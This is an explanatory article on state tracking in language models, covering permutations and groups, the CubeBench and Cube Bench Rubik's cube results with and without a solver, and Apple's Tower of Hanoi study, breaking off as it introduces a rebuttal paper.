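# State tracking over long sequences of moves in language models: why accuracy collapses without an outside solver

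## What is state tracking, and why does the order of operations matter?

State tracking is the task of working out the current state of something from its starting state and a list of the changes made since. A spectator at a shell game does this when following one ball under three moving cups. A chess player does it when reading a game from a list of moves without a board, and a programmer does it when working out what a variable contains after forty lines of code have run. The list does not contain the answer, so it has to be computed.

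Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can easily follow a handful of changes but fail when the list runs to dozens or thousands. Most of these failures disappear when the same models are given an ordinary program that does part of the work. Researchers disagree about what that shows, partly because they use words like "planning" and "depth" to mean different things in different papers.

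The state is everything one must know at a given moment to work out what the next operation will do. An operation is a single change, such as one swap of two cups, and the length of a task is the number of operations a model has to follow or write out. In *LEAPS*, a set of tests for models that read very long inputs, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) define the task formally as starting from a state q₀, applying the changes m₁ to m_T in order, and reporting the state q_T. They add that the state itself need not grow with the number of operations. The positions of the balls take up no more room after a million swaps than after one. But each additional operation is another chance for error, and a single missed update can make the final answer wrong.

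### Swaps and sums

Swapping the letters in positions 1 and 2 of the row ABC gives BAC, and then swapping those in positions 2 and 3 gives BCA. Making the same two swaps on ABC in the opposite order gives ACB, then CAB. Mathematicians call operations non-commutative when the result depends on their order.

Addition gives the same result in any order. 3 + 5 + 2 always makes 10, so someone adding a long column of figures can sort it first, or count the 5s and multiply, and the only state to track is a running total. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a simpler example, a light switch. To know whether the light is on, you only need its starting position and whether the number of flips was odd or even. Counting is not enough when the operations are swaps of letters, because their order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then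 the last two gives BCA, but making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

When order matters, the effect of a mistake also depends on the other steps. Skipping a 5 in a long sum leaves the total off by 5 wherever the 5 appears, but skipping one swap leaves two letters in each other's places, and which two depends on the other swaps in the list.

A task can depend on the order of operations and still be easy. If a program sets x to 4 and, many lines later, sets x to 2, a reader only has to find the last assignment and can ignore everything before it. Swaps are harder because the earlier moves still matter. To know what is in position 1 after swapping positions 1 and 2, a reader has to know what was in position 2 before, which depends on the swap before that, and so on back to the start. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks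 updates along these lines, from constants that never change at the bottom to swaps at the top.

### Permutations and groups

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of things. Three letters have six permutations and five letters have 120, and a series of swaps can produce any of them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes a permutation of five objects as a string of digits that give each object's new position. For example, 42315 sends the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first place and leaves the others where they are, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 to that row gives DBAEC. Any two permutations applied in sequence are equivalent to a single permutation, in this case 32514.

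A group is a collection of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. It must also include an operation that does nothing and, for every operation, one that undoes it. One can split a list of group operations into consecutive chunks, work out the net effect of each chunk, and then combine those effects, as long as the chunks stay in order. The hours on a clock face also form a group, with addition as the operation. This group is commutative, so adding five hours and then three gives the same hour as adding three and then five.

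The word problem is the task of working out the net effect of a list of group operations. Much of the research on state tracking uses it because it involves little besides state tracking. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) uses clock addition as the commutative case and permutations of five objects as the non-commutative one. This allowed the researchers to vary the size of the state and the length of the list separately, without a story that a model could misread.

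Five objects may sound like a toy. But Merrill and colleagues found the same structure inside a story in which five people trade coins, inside Python code that swaps entries in a list, and inside a record of chess moves that gives only the square each piece left and the square it reached. (Five is also the number at which permutations start to form what mathematicians call a non-solvable group, the property on which the theoretical case against today's networks rests.)

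### The Rubik's cube

The Rubik's cube is a familiar permutation puzzle with 54 stickers, nine on each of its six faces. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a simulated cube and writes the cube's state as a string of 54 characters, one for each sticker's colour. The models can give 12 commands, a quarter turn of any of the six faces in either direction. Each turn permutes the stickers, and the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable positions.

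The depth of a position is the smallest number of moves needed to solve it. Rokicki and Davidson (2014), in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*, counted the positions at each depth: 12 at depth 1, 114 at depth 2, 10,011 at depth 4 and 76,843,595 at depth 8. The maximum depth is 26.

Counting the 114 positions by hand shows where order matters on a cube. There are 12 × 12 = 144 sequences of two quarter turns. Twelve of them turn a face and then turn it back, which leaves the cube unchanged. Another 12 turn one face the same way twice, and these give only 6 positions because a half turn comes out the same in either direction. Then 24 sequences turn two opposite faces, such as left and right, which share no stickers, so the order makes no difference and 12 positions result. The other 96 turn neighbouring faces, where front-then-right and right-then-front end in different positions,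 and all 96 positions are distinct.

Depths from different sources are not always comparable. If a half turn counts as one move instead of two, the deepest position needs 20 moves, as Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues proved in *God's Number is 20* (2010). A solution can also be much longer than the position's depth. Methods that a person can memorise typically take more than forty moves, about twice the most that any position requires. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar's *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "depth" to mean length, the number of updates in the list.

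### Tracking, executing and searching

The row of letters can serve as a small puzzle. The goal is to get back to ABC, and the only legal moves are the left swap (positions 1 and 2) and the right swap (positions 2 and 3).

State tracking means applying a given list of moves in order to find the final state, without choosing any of the moves. For example, a left swap exchanges the first two letters of a row, and a right swap exchanges the last two. If the row starts as ABC, a left swap, a right swap and another left swap change it to BAC, then BCA, and finally the answer, CBA.

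Execution means carrying out a known procedure step by step without error. For example, you can sort any row of three letters by swapping the first two if they are out of alphabetical order, doing the same with the last two, and then checking the first two again. Starting from CAB, the first step swaps C and A to give ACB, the second swaps C and B to give ABC, and the third changes nothing. The procedure determines each move, but applying it requires knowing the current order of the letters at every step.

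Search means finding the moves without being given a procedure. From CAB, a left swap gives ACB and a right swap gives CBA, and neither is the goal. The search continues from both, and a right swap turns ACB into the goal, ABC, so the puzzle has depth 2. The planning literature usually uses "planning" to mean this kind of search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) notes that artificial intelligence and cognitive science have both long treated planning as search through a tree of possible futures.

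Finding a sequence of moves takes much more work than following one, and the gap widens as the sequence gets longer. Following eight turns of a cube takes eight updates. Finding an eight-turn solution by blind search means checking tens of millions of positions, because each additional quarter turn multiplies the number of positions by about nine until the cube begins to run out of new ones. Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions to check, but someone or something has to do it.

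The abilities also build on each other, which is why studies easily mix them. Searching requires tracking the state along every branch. Execution usually involves tracking too, but not always. The fixed script "left, right, left" reverses any row of three letters, and a model that has memorised it can write it out without tracking where any letter is. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) makes this distinction, using the terms simulation and scripting. It describes its own model's behaviour as closer to simulation but acknowledges that it cannot rule out the repetition of a pattern.

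When a puzzle requires several skills at once, a model's failure doesn't show which skill it lacked. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the 8-puzzle, eight sliding tiles in a three-by-three frame, where a model must keep track of the board, make only legal moves and choose moves that lead to the goal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tries to test only execution. It gives models a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. Each turn lists the words to look up, and the model must add their values to a running sum. Because the question supplies the plan and the order of the additions doesn't change the total, neither search nor ordering can explain a failure.

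There is some statistical evidence that following moves and finding them are separate abilities in language models too. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open models 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds and looked for the number of separate skills that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two skills fitted better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The team interprets them as judging single moves (whether a move is legal and what it changes) and judging what can be reached from a given position. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but did little for the second. The biggest model had 27 billion parameters, so the split may look different in the strongest commercial systems.

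### Where the state can be held

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. During a pass, the input goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. The model can perform more consecutive steps only by writing a token and reading it back in on the next pass, as He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

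A model can keep the state in its activations. Most current language models are transformers, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes why this is difficult for them. Each updated state depends on the one before, so it has to be computed in a later layer, and after enough updates the model runs out of layers. Networks can delay this by working in chunks. Li and colleagues trained models on permutations and found that they combined neighbouring operations, then neighbouring chunks, doubling the span at each layer. At that rate, three layers cover eight operations and ten layers cover about a thousand. The team found no sign that the models simulated the swaps one at a time.

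Models without such special training may not keep a running state at all. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects being moved into, out of and between seven boxes. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read facts out of the activations. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes could tell whether an object was in the box named in the question nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They identified which box each object was in less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to gather what it needs about one box once it reads the question. However, these probes detect only information in a simple form, so the model could hold a fuller record of the boxes that they miss. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

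A guessing game shows the problem. A user told Gemini 3 Fast, a Google model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number fits all three answers. Mozer and colleagues, who report the exchange, add that other models may have been trained to avoid this particular mistake.

A model can also keep the state in written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a lot of this text first. On the letter puzzle it might write BAC, then BCA, then CBA, and each new row requires only the previous row and one swap. Rezaee and colleagues measured the benefit in 2024 models with a task in which three people in a line swap places and the model must say whether one person is now to the left or right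 of another. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and 84% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o did well even without written reasoning.

To test whether the text carries the state or the model reaches its answer some other way, He and colleagues trained small transformers on word problems. With the written chain, the models were right at every length from 8 to 128 operations. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar dependence in training. To learn to add up to twenty numbers modulo 5, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote the running totals after reading the list. It needed about two million if it had to give each total as it read each number, without its earlier totals to look back on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make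 the general point in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a long enough step-by-step computation in a transformer has to pass through the written reasoning.

Writing the state down does not guarantee that the model will use it. In a number-guessing game, the Thinking version of Gemini 3 chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again instead of saying the guess was right.

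The third place is a program outside the model. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands or code, seeing the result, and continuing. The programs it can call are its tools, and one of them may be a solver, an ordinary program that finds a correct solution by exact search. In *CubeBench* the agent gets up to 20 rounds of writing down a thought, running code and reading the output, while a simulator keeps the true colours of all 54 stickers. When the agent can read the full string of colours at any time, it has little need to remember the cube between rounds, but it still has to find the moves. It can therefore fail on a deep scramble without losing track of the cube's state.

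The rules of a test often determine where a model can store the state. Yen and colleagues told their models not to use code, and *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* ruled out outside tools, both to test what a model could do alone. Other tests allow code, and the same model can then score very differently on the same puzzle.

A wrong answer to the CAB puzzle therefore doesn't show which ability failed or where the model was keeping the state. The model may have updated the row incorrectly, misapplied the sorting rule or stopped searching too early. It may have kept the row in its activations, in its text, in a program or nowhere. The same is true of a failure on a cube or a list of ten thousand swaps.

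## What happened when agents were asked to solve a Rubik's cube?

*CubeBench* (Gao et al., December 2025; ICLR 2026) tested 17 language models on scrambled Rubik's cubes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved three quarters of the positions that need one to four moves, and no model solved any position that needs eight or more. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a solver, it solved 19 of the 20 hard positions.

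Gao and colleagues interpret the zeros as direct evidence that models cannot mentally track a state over many moves. That seems doubtful, because the agents could look at the cube after every move. The published runs suggest that the agents failed mostly at search, which GPT-5 did with programs it had written itself.

### The test

An agent has 30 minutes for its 20 rounds. A single block of code can contain a loop that turns the cube thousands of times, and the rules set no limit on the number of turns. The agent passes if the cube ends up solved.

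The researchers chose five positions at each of eight depths, calling depths 1 to 4 short and depths 8, 12, 16 and 20 long. An exact solver confirmed the depth of every position. Each position comes in four formats, which makes 160 tasks per model. One full run of GPT-5 used 59.3 million tokens and cost about $153, which may be why there are so few positions.

In the first format the agent reads a 54-character string of sticker colours, which for a solved cube is nine Rs, then nine Gs, nine Bs, nine Ys, nine Os and nine Ws. In the second it sees a picture of the cube unfolded flat. The other two formats show only part of the cube, either one face or a corner with the three faces around it, and the agent can change its viewpoint without turning any faces.

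### Scores without help

When the cube was given as a text string, GPT-5 passed 75% of the short tasks. gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4 each passed 20%, Kimi K2 passed 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 10%. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, passed 5% each, and the other seven passed none. All seventeen models scored 0% on the long tasks.

Pictures lowered scores. GPT-5 fell to 0.20 on short tasks with the unfolded picture and 0.05 with the corner view, but scored 0.40 when it was shown one face at a time. No other model scored above 0.10 in any picture format.

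Gao and colleagues also trained a small conventional neural network, with five layers of 256 units, to solve cubes by trial and error. It matched GPT-5's score of 0.75 on the short text tasks and used about five moves per task. It also scored 0.00 on the long ones, where it had up to 400 moves.

Each score covers 20 tasks, five positions at each of four depths, so one position is worth 0.05. Zero out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that could solve 14% of such positions would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty. At depth 8, the easiest of the long depths, there are only five positions, and a model with a 45% chance on each would miss all five about as often. The researchers repeated the test three times per position for the best models and again found no passes at depth 8, but these were repeats on the same five cubes. All seventeen models failed, which is better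 evidence that the long tasks were out of reach for the models of 2025 as a group.

In the repeated runs, GPT-5's accuracy declined gradually but stayed high on positions up to four moves from the goal, while Grok-4 could solve positions one move away and mostly failed from two moves on. Nobody tested positions five, six or seven moves away, so GPT-5's accuracy collapsed somewhere in that gap, where the search space grows enormously.

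### How much bigger is the search at depth 8?

*CubeBench* counts a half turn as one move when it measures depth. Gao and colleagues say in their code repository that positions at depth 20 are so rare that they had to import them from a published list. That fits the maximum depth of 20 when half turns count as one move, not the maximum of 26 when only quarter turns do. *Known Distance-20 Positions in the Half-Turn Metric* lists 102,764,490 depth-20 positions as of April 2024, a tiny fraction of the cube's total.

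With half turns as single moves, *God's Number is 20* gives these counts:

| Depth | Positions at exactly that depth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 243 |
| 3 | 3,240 |
| 4 | 43,239 |
| 8 | 1,332,343,288 |
| 12 | 40,374,425,656,248 |
| 16 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | about 490 million |

There are about 31,000 times as many positions at depth 8 as at depth 4. In total, 46,741 positions lie within four moves of the solved cube and about 1.44 billion lie within eight.

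GPT-5 turned the cube an average of about 86,000 times per short text task and about 438,000 times per long one. That is too many turns to work through in written reasoning, so programs must have been trying sequences and undoing them. That many turns is enough to check everything within four moves, but too few by a factor of more than 3,000 to check everything within eight. A blind search of this size would do well at four moves and almost never succeed at eight, whether or not the model running it could follow a long list of moves.

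The agents' commands widen the gap further because a half turn takes two commands. A third of the cube's possible moves are half turns, so a typical eight-move solution contains two or three of them and takes ten or eleven commands. Since each extra quarter turn multiplies the number of positions by about nine, searching command by command for a ten-command solution means checking roughly six billion positions.

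One much better way to search is to work from both ends, listing every position within four moves of the solved cube and every position within four moves of the scrambled one, then looking for a position on both lists. This solves any depth-8 cube with about 93,000 positions in total, fewer than GPT-5's average number of turns. The interpreter that ran the agents' code stopped any block that did too many calculations, so an agent would probably have had to spread the work over several rounds. At depth 12 the same method needs about 16 million positions, which is much less realistic under these limits.

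### What the agents' programs did

Gao and colleagues print nine case studies, some with the agents' full code. One GPT-5 run starts with a failure. The model had assumed how the stickers move when a face turns, and its assumption did not match the simulator. So it scrambled the cube at random several times, compared the string before and after each kind of turn, and worked out where all 54 stickers go. From then on its program could simulate the cube in ordinary variables without touching the real one. (The turn counts above therefore leave out some of the searching, because the simulator only counts turns of the real cube.)

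GPT-5 then wrote a beam search, which kept only the 1,500 positions with the fewest stickers out of place at each step. There are 1,068 positions three quarter turns from a given start, so the program discarded nothing until the fourth turn and checked every position within four quarter turns. Beyond that it relied on the sticker count, which is a poor guide because solving the cube often requires moving more stickers out of place first.

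The search found a four-move solution, so the position's depth is at most four, but Gao and colleagues label it depth 8. Either the label is wrong or GPT-5 solved a position from the depth-8 group, which would contradict the zero for that group. A wrong label seems more likely, since the zeros hold everywhere else.

In a run on a depth-12 position, GPT-5 chose the better method and searched from both ends. It set the program to look up to five turns from the solved cube and five from the scramble, and when that failed, six from the scramble. That search covered at most eleven turns and the position needed at least twelve, so it could not have succeeded even with unlimited time. To save work, the program also never turned the same face twice in a row, which rules out nearly every solution with a half turn. Its list of positions within five turns of the solved cube had only 9,732 entries, although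 11,205 positions lie within four quarter turns. The interpreter killed the program during the six-turn attempt. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to weak pruning against exponential growth. Growth did make the problem hard, but the program also had errors that a careful programmer would have caught.

Weaker models used cruder searches. On another depth-12 position, gpt-oss-120b wrote a loop that walked randomly through a space of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, making up to 20,000 turns with a 5% chance of undoing each one.

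In the most interesting failure, the same model started from a position labelled depth 8. It first tried every sequence of up to five moves, which is too few, and ran out of allowed calculations. It then switched from searching to the beginner's method, which solves the cube layer by layer. The method builds a cross on the bottom face, places the bottom corners and then the middle edges, and finishes the top layer with a few memorised sequences. It takes many more moves than necessary, but it needs almost no search and works from any position, whatever its depth.

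gpt-oss-120b described the stages correctly. Its program went wrong on a table that says which characters of the string belong to which piece of the cube. For example, the table put the top sticker of the upper front edge at index 42, which is a corner, when it belongs at 43. A few rounds later the model wrote that the first two layers were finished, and then noticed that its "earlier mappings had mistakes" and started again with a corrected table and a program for all the stages. It ran, and the cube was still scrambled.

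An agent with a correct beginner's-method program would pass all the long tasks without finding short solutions or following any moves in its own reasoning. The score of 0.00 therefore means that no 2025 model wrote and debugged such a program, or a good enough search, in 20 rounds. This is a real limitation in programming about a cube, but it is only weak evidence of how many turns a model can follow.

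### Taking away the code

Gao and colleagues came closer to testing the models themselves in one experiment on the short text tasks. They stopped the agent from writing loops and conditions, so it had to list its moves in advance, as in an ordinary tool call.

GPT-5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, or five of the 20 positions, which is what a model would score by solving every one-move position and nothing else. It went from using about 27,000 times as many turns as the shortest solution to about 73 times as many. gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.20 to zero and Kimi K2 from 0.15 to zero. Models that had not relied on large searches changed little. Grok-4 rose from 0.20 to 0.30, a difference of two positions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.10 to 0.15, a difference of one.

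So most of GPT-5's lead came from the programs it wrote. But this version does not isolate state tracking, because an agent could look at the cube between rounds and still had to find the moves. *CubeBench* has no task in which the agent is given the turns and only has to report the resulting position.

### Hints about progress

If agents struggle because they cannot tell whether they are getting closer, feedback should help. Gao and colleagues told the agent after every turn how much a score had changed. They tried three scores: the number of stickers in the right place, the number of finished faces, and the number of stages completed in the beginner's method.

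On long tasks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored 0.00 with every kind of hint and in every format. Hints had mixed effects on short text tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.75 without hints, 0.85 with the face count, 0.65 with the sticker count and 0.50 with the stage count. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.05 to 0.25 with the sticker count.

None of these scores measures distance to the solution. In one run, GPT-5 had a cube three moves from solved and, as a hint, a score based on the beginner's stages. Its first program tried single turns and pairs, kept whatever raised the score, and made random turns when it got stuck. After 1,210 turns, the score was back where it started. A cube can be three moves from solved with no stage complete, so the score didn't guide the program toward the solution. GPT-5 completed a stage only when it ignored the hint and searched directly for the bottom cross.

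The hints helped GPT-5 most with pictures. In the corner view, the sticker count raised its short-task score from 0.05 to 0.50. The feedback may not have helped the model see the cube, though. In the run that Gao and colleagues print, on a position three moves deep, GPT-5 did not use the picture. It tried sequences of up to three turns, kept those that raised the feedback score, and displayed the image once at the end.

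### Adding a solver

The researchers then gave three of the models a program that solves the cube with Herbert Kociemba's two-phase method. The first phase orients every corner and edge correctly and brings the four middle-layer edges into that layer, though not necessarily to their final positions. The second phase solves the cube using only turns that preserve this arrangement, which are any turn of the top and bottom faces and half turns of the other four. In both phases, the program uses large precomputed tables to look up the minimum number of moves a position could still need, and abandons branches that cannot finish within the move limit. Its solutions usually take 20 moves or fewer, though they are not always the shortest.

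There were two versions of the tool. The strict version accepts only its own way of writing down a cube, which differs from the one the agent sees. The simulator lists the faces as front, back, left, right, up and down, and writes colours. The solver wants up, right, front, down, left and back, and face names in place of colours. The converting version accepts the simulator's string as it is. These are the scores on long tasks:

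| Model and format | No solver | Strict solver | Converting solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, unfolded picture | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, one face at a time | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, corner view | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 20 tasks per cell, a change from none to 19 is too large to be chance. Everything else about the text task stayed the same, including the 20 rounds, the depth of the positions and the need to apply the moves in the right order. The solver took over the search for those moves but not state tracking, which the simulator was already doing in both conditions. The agent could also put the solver's answer into a loop instead of writing out its turns one by one.

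The gap between the two versions of the tool comes from translating the cube's state into the string the solver expects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven fewer positions out of 20 when it had to do this itself. GPT-5 worked out the translation by trial and error. On one depth-8 position, the solver rejected its first string because some edges were undefined. After several failed corrections, GPT-5 wrote a program that tried all 4,096 ways of rotating the six faces and kept the first in which all twelve edges were pieces that exist on a real cube. This fixed the back face, which had been upside down. The solver then returned a 14-move solution, which took 22 commands because each half turn had to be split in two, and GPT-5 carried it out and solved the cube.

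With the strict solver, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 85% of the long text tasks but only 35% of the short ones. With the converting solver, it passed all of them. The gap between long and short tasks is hard to explain, because translating a cube is no harder at depth 2 than at depth 20. The model may have been more inclined to try easy-looking cubes without the tool, but this is a guess.

### When the agent sees only a corner

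The solver did not help with the corner view. All three models scored 0.00 on both short and long tasks, even with the converting version of the solver. A solver needs the colors of all 54 stickers, and the agents could not work these out from slanted views of three faces at a time.

GPT-5 did well with single faces because a face is a regular grid, so it could write a program to sample the pixels and match them to six colours. It had to debug the program in a run on the unfolded picture, because an early version discarded nearly white pixels as background and undercounted the white stickers. When the cube is seen from a corner, the faces are distorted and the grid no longer lines up with the pixels. In the run that Gao and colleagues print, GPT-5 grouped coloured pixels into 27 clusters, one for each visible sticker, and tried to sort these into three faces. After five views it had no yellow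 face and several stickers without a colour. The solver rejected the string because it did not have nine stickers of each colour.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00 on long tasks, with or without a solver, whichever kind of picture they were given. Reading the cube from a picture was hard enough to make them fail. A benchmark that used only pictures would have shown no benefit from a solver for these models, and readers might have concluded that planning was not a problem.

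### Choosing moves one at a time

*Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025), a separate benchmark with almost the same name, involves no code. It gave multiple-choice questions about cubes to seven models that can read images: Gemini 2.5 Pro and six open models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In the main test, a model sees the current cube and four possible moves. If it picks a move that brings the cube as close to solved as possible, the simulator makes the move and shows the new cube. The first wrong choice ends the attempt, and the score is the share of the necessary moves that the model got right.

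Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% when the cube was one move from solved and 10% when it was the most moves from solved in the test. The open models started at about 20 to 26%, close to what guessing among four options would give, and fell to between 6 and 9%.

One mistake ends the attempt, so some decline on deeper cubes is inevitable, but accumulated errors cannot explain a drop this large. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time at every step would, on average, get through about 40% of a 20-move solution, the longest any cube needs. Gemini must have chosen moves less accurately on deeper cubes from the start. Another version of the test supports this. Anand and Shareghi let the models answer "I don't know", in which case the simulator made a correct move and the attempt continued. Five moves from solved, Gemini was right in 28.6% of the cases where it chose a move, barely better than guessing.

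In this test, the model sees the cube's true state before every choice, so it does not have to remember anything. It is given four moves and has to judge which one shortens the path to the solution, which takes some form of looking ahead. When the cube is one move from solved, looking ahead means imagining a single turn and checking whether it solves the cube. At five moves, there are hundreds of thousands of positions to consider, unless the model can estimate well how far a position is from solved.

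Anand and Shareghi gave models a cube position and one move, and asked whether the move would bring the cube closer to solved, take it further away or leave the distance unchanged. Gemini was right 79% of the time at depth 1, 65% at depth 2 and 62% at depth 3. The open models scored between 27 and 41% on this three-way question, and did little or no better than chance once their scores were corrected for the answers each model tended to favour. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for instance, mostly answered that a move would take the cube further from solved.

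Some of the open models could read the cube accurately. GLM-4.5V copied the front face without a mistake in 96% of pictures at depth 3, compared with 84% for Gemini. But when the cube was one move from solved, GLM-4.5V picked the right move only 31% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini.

Anand and Shareghi also tested whether models could recover from a mistake by letting them continue for six more moves after their first error on a depth-3 cube. Gemini solved 40% of these cubes and the other models at most 8%. Gemini's figure is only a rough indication, because its error range of about 12 to 77% corresponds to two cubes out of five. Anand and Shareghi count it as a weakness that no model recovered in a single move, but after a mistake on a three-move path the cube is usually two or more moves from solved, which makes a one-move recovery impossible.

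The two benchmarks gave similar results where they overlap. Without code, the strongest models of 2025 could usually finish a cube that was one move from solved, but they almost always failed when it was a few moves further away. Neither benchmark shows how much better the models could do with far more written reasoning, because *CubeBench* ran GPT-5 at an unspecified reasoning setting, and Anand and Shareghi had the models answer in a strict one-line format.

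### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published *CubeBench* solve rates for models from the second half of 2026. Research with cubes has continued, but mostly on other questions. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses a 2×2×2 cube and makes it harder by adding random turns to the scramble. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) includes the cube as one of nine puzzles.

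*Thinking with Patterns* (2026) takes its cubes from *CubeBench* but does not require agents to solve them. An agent starts with all 54 stickers hidden, uncovers one per round, and infers as many of the others as it can. The paper leaves out the moves because a solver's plan is meaningless if the reconstructed cube is wrong. This fits the results with pictures, where models with a perfect solver still failed because they could not describe the cube to it correctly.

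The zeros on long tasks are therefore results for models from 2025. If a newer agent scores well, examining its code will be as important as looking at its score. A working program that uses the beginner's method solves a depth-20 cube about as easily as a depth-8 one, so a single correct table of sticker positions could raise the score from 0.00 to 1.00.

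## Was the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi real?

Solving a scrambled cube is mostly a search problem, so the cube tests reveal little about whether a model can follow a long procedure it already knows. The Tower of Hanoi tests this more directly, because a short rule gives every move. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with eight or nine. Critics blamed the test, and they were right about some of Apple's puzzles, but models still failed at eight disks when other researchers shortened the answers.

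### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. Each move shifts a single disk, which must be the uppermost one on its peg, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.

To move eight disks, the player has to move the top seven to the middle peg, move the largest disk across, and then move the seven again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the length of the shortest solution and adds one move. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

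Finding these moves takes no search. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk moves one peg in a fixed direction, wrapping from the last peg to the first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who knows this rule has nothing to decide but must still know which disk is on top of each peg. The puzzle therefore tests execution and involves some state tracking.

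### Apple's experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all of which could be made gradually larger. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row have to swap places by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, stacks of lettered blocks have to be rearranged into a new order.

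The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, the team ran Claude with its reasoning switched off and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. The models had no tools and had to write out every move. They got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator replayed their moves. One illegal move made an answer wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

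Claude solved nearly every five-disk tower and almost none with eight or more disks. R1 solved 18% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. On the other puzzles, accuracy collapsed at very different solution lengths. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. In Blocks World, accuracy reached zero only at about 30 blocks.

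On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while writing less. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on the largest ones both kinds of model failed.

Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since working out a solution should take much more effort than following one. The prompt may have told the models nothing new, because the Hanoi procedure is in many textbooks, so the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement.

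The Checker Jumping result is weaker than it looks. The procedure in that prompt tries each possible move for each checker and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it faithfully still has to search through dead ends. Only the Hanoi prompt removed the search. (*LEAD* supplies the optimal strategy for both puzzles and has models answer in a form that separates a wrong choice of move from a wrong update of the board, as *LEAD* (2026) explains.)

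The models' written reasoning also shrank once puzzles passed roughly the size where accuracy collapsed, after growing with puzzle size up to then. The models were mostly well below their output limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues describe it as a limit on how far reasoning can scale. A simpler explanation is that the models predicted a very long answer and stopped working it out.

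### A rebuttal that began as a joke

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 10 June 2025), the first published rebuttal, argued that the design of the experiments caused the collapse. Its listed lead author, "C. Opus", is Claude Opus 4, an AI model made by Anthropic. Alex Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy.

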